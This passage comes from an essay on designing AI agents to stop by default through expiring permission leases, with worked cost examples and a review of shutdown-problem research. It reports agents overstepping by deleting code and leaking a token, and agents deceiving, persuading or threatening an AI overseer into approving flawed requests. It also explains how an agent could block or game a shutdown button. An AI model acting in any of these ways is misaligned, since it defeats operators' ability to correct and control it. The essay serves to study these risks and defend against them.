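Expiry also works when nobody acts. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An escalator keeps running by default, so its safety depends on someone noticing the danger, understanding it and pressing the button.

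AI systems often continue in the same way. Perez had two language models classify reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. In cases involving agents where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the legal authority. Permission that expires unless renewed could supply those means, but it would not have prevented all these incidents, since a person or program that saw nothing wrong would have kept renewing it.

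### When everything stops at once

The same property means that an outage of the renewal service also stops agents from doing useful or urgent work. The harm depends on how long each outage lasts as well as on the total downtime. A renewal service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Five-minute leases that agents renew every minute would outlast every outage if that time were split into about 175 failures of three minutes each, but they would hardly help in a single nine-hour failure. An operator can add an independent second renewal service, or let agents fall back to harmless work such as reading and drafting during an outage.

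An operator should also be able to stop some agents without stopping the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A legal order caused this shutdown, not a lost signal, but a single lease covering all of a company's agents would create the same problem.

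### Damage done with valid permission

An agent with valid permission can still do harm, much as a bomber crew with a genuine go-code could have attacked because of a false warning. Anthropic keeps a log of such mistakes by its agents. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted remote copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes these mistakes to agents trying to help but going beyond what the user intended.

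A short lease helps with harm that builds up, such as a long series of small wrong payments. It does little to prevent a single disastrous act, because a command to delete a database takes less than a second. To prevent such an act, the operator needs narrower permission or a check on the act itself.

Those checks are imperfect too. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Shajari adds that writing a requirement into an agent's permissions guarantees nothing if no one can reliably observe or enforce it. A rule such as "do only what the user would want" is hard to enforce, unlike a 500-pound limit on payments.

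### From blocking a stop to obtaining approval

An agent that plans ahead may treat being stopped as something to avoid. Soares and colleagues studied this in a three-step model in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets one reward for doing its work and another for shutting down if they press the button.

Suppose that finishing the work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 7. If it could prevent the press by giving up 1, it would get 9, so it gains by interfering. If shutting down were worth 15, the agent's expected value would be 12.5 if it left the button alone, and it would get 14 by giving up 1 to have the button pressed.

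Soares and colleagues show two problems with compensating an agent so that it expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. The agent will not give up any reward to make sure that its subagents can be shut down. It may also use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so the agent expects 5. It can raise this to 10 by building a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, because the compensation then assumes that the coin would have landed heads.

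Stop by default changes how an agent could finish its task more often. Suppose an operator wants to stop the agent in one case out of five. Under continue by default, the agent finishes 80 per cent of the time and could raise this to 100 per cent by blocking every stop signal. Under stop by default, it also finishes 80 per cent of the time, but blocking the operator's approvals would reduce this to zero. To finish more often, it would have to obtain approval in cases where the operator would otherwise refuse.

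The agent therefore has just as much to gain, but by different means. It now benefits from keeping the link to its operator working, which is a welcome change. Soares and colleagues include maintaining safety measures among their requirements for a *corrigible* agent, one that tolerates or assists correction. But the agent also benefits from persuading the operator, hiding bad news or forging the approval.

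In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even an agent devoted to human welfare could have reason to manage the people who can overrule it, because it could do so without harming anyone. The argument applies only to agents that treat their goals as settled and see no value in correction. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such agents are.

There is better evidence that agents *can* influence an approver. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents submit flawed requests to an overseer that was also an AI agent. The requests included code with a known type of security weakness and a research report that departed from its registered plan. In runs where the agent followed its instructions, persuasion raised the approval rate by about 18 percentage points and deception by about 36. Threats raised it by 15 points in those runs, but by only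 6 across all runs.

These agents were instructed to influence the overseer, so the results show that they could do it, not that they would without instructions. They could also keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended with the overseer's first decision. Some of the increase may therefore have come from having more chances. A real agent has the same advantage if it may ask again after every refusal. An operator can limit repeated requests and keep the agent's arguments away from the approver. Anthropic keeps the arguments out by showing its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's text and the results from its tools made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

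### When an agent has reason to ask

It would be better if the agent wanted the operator's honest judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would. A robot whose goal is to serve a person can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether it may go ahead. If the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person judges well, the robot does best to wait, because the person's decision shows whether the plan is good.

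The table uses invented values to show how much depends on the person. A good action scores 10, a bad one scores −10, and switching off scores 0. The approval rates in the last row come from Anthropic's figures for all requests and for dangerous commands.

| What the robot does | It is 60% sure the action is good | It is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Asks someone who always judges correctly | 6.0 | 9.0 |
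| Asks someone who approves 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones | 2.4 | 7.9 |

A confident robot does slightly better by bypassing a person who approves almost everything. Habitual approval therefore weakens the check and also gives the agent less reason to ask.

Later work has narrowed the result further. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's uncertainty has to fall within a fairly narrow range. A robot that is too sure and knows that the person is irrational has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot knows things the person does not. It sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, and a limited ability to communicate can make it defer less.

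*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result assumes an AI system already trying to do what the person wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The theory is therefore a weak basis for trusting an agent to ask for approval, which is a good reason to have services refuse actions that lack it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. It also drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should do so. With leases, such an agent could let its permission lapse.

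### What the law leaves open

Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The US Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems, although a member introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

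Permission that expires solves part of this problem, because no one has to order the stop. But someone still has to decide who may renew the permission and who may restart the agents after it lapses. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent system at every point where someone could halt it, with fallbacks in case the stop fails.

Legal responsibility is also unclear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was legally valid. The paper proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking the agent's legal authority as it acts, but this still needs testing in practice. A lease could help by recording who signed each renewal. If a program signs them all, the record should also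 name the person responsible for the program.

### Three agents that hear nothing

The inequality from the bomber case can help an operator choose a default. Stop by default is better when

*f* × *r* × *W* > (1 − *f*) × *g* × *M*

For an agent, *f* is the chance that the operator wants it to stop, *W* is the harm if it wrongly continues, and *M* is the harm if it wrongly stops. *r* is the chance of losing a cancellation, and *g* is the chance of losing a renewal. The numbers below are invented, and *r* and *g* are equal unless stated otherwise.

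A coding agent with access to a company's live systems should usually stop when it hears nothing from its operator. Suppose that in a given hour there is a 1 per cent chance that the operator wants it to stop, that wrongly continuing would cost 5,000 pounds, and that wrongly stopping would waste 20 pounds of work. The expected loss is then 50 pounds from continuing and 19.80 pounds from stopping, so stopping is better. The agent can save its work and resume later from the last version.

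If renewals were five times as likely to get lost as cancellations, the right-hand side would rise to 99 and stopping by default would no longer be the better choice. The operator should then make renewals more reliable before relying on them. Continuing by default could also be better if the agent works on an isolated copy, where wrongly continuing might cost only 50 pounds. The agent could keep working on the copy without a renewal, as long as it needed fresh permission to release the code.

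A payment agent should pause. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong payment costs 10,000 pounds, and that a short delay costs 1 pound. Going ahead then loses an average of 10 pounds per payment, while pausing loses about 1 pound. Pausing is also better than abandoning the task, because an agent that lost its record of the payments already sent might pay some suppliers twice after a restart. Before payments resume, the service should recheck each one that is waiting, as Shajari's simulated trading system did with queued orders.

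On the day wages are due, a delay might cost 50 pounds per payment, and continuing would be the better choice under the inequality. The operator can avoid this conflict by approving the payroll in advance, with permission that lasts past the deadline but covers only the listed people and amounts.

An agent that monitors hospital patients and alerts nurses should continue if it loses contact with its operator. A nurse can check an unnecessary alert and dismiss it, but if the agent stops, the patients may have nobody watching them. If the harm from an unnecessary alert counts as 1 and the expected harm from leaving patients unwatched counts as 100, then a 1 per cent chance that the operator wants the agent to stop gives an expected harm of 0.01 for continuing and 99 for stopping. Even if that chance were 90 per cent, the figures would be 0.9 and 10. The agent should also warn staff that it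 has lost contact, so that someone can check on it or take over.

Permission to *treat* patients needs a separate lease. If the same agent can change a drug pump's dose, a wrong change could kill, so that permission should lapse when renewals stop. The pump would then normally keep to the dose a clinician last set while the agent calls for help. But an unchanged dose can become dangerous as a patient's condition changes, so the pump needs its own safety limits and a staff member close enough to respond.
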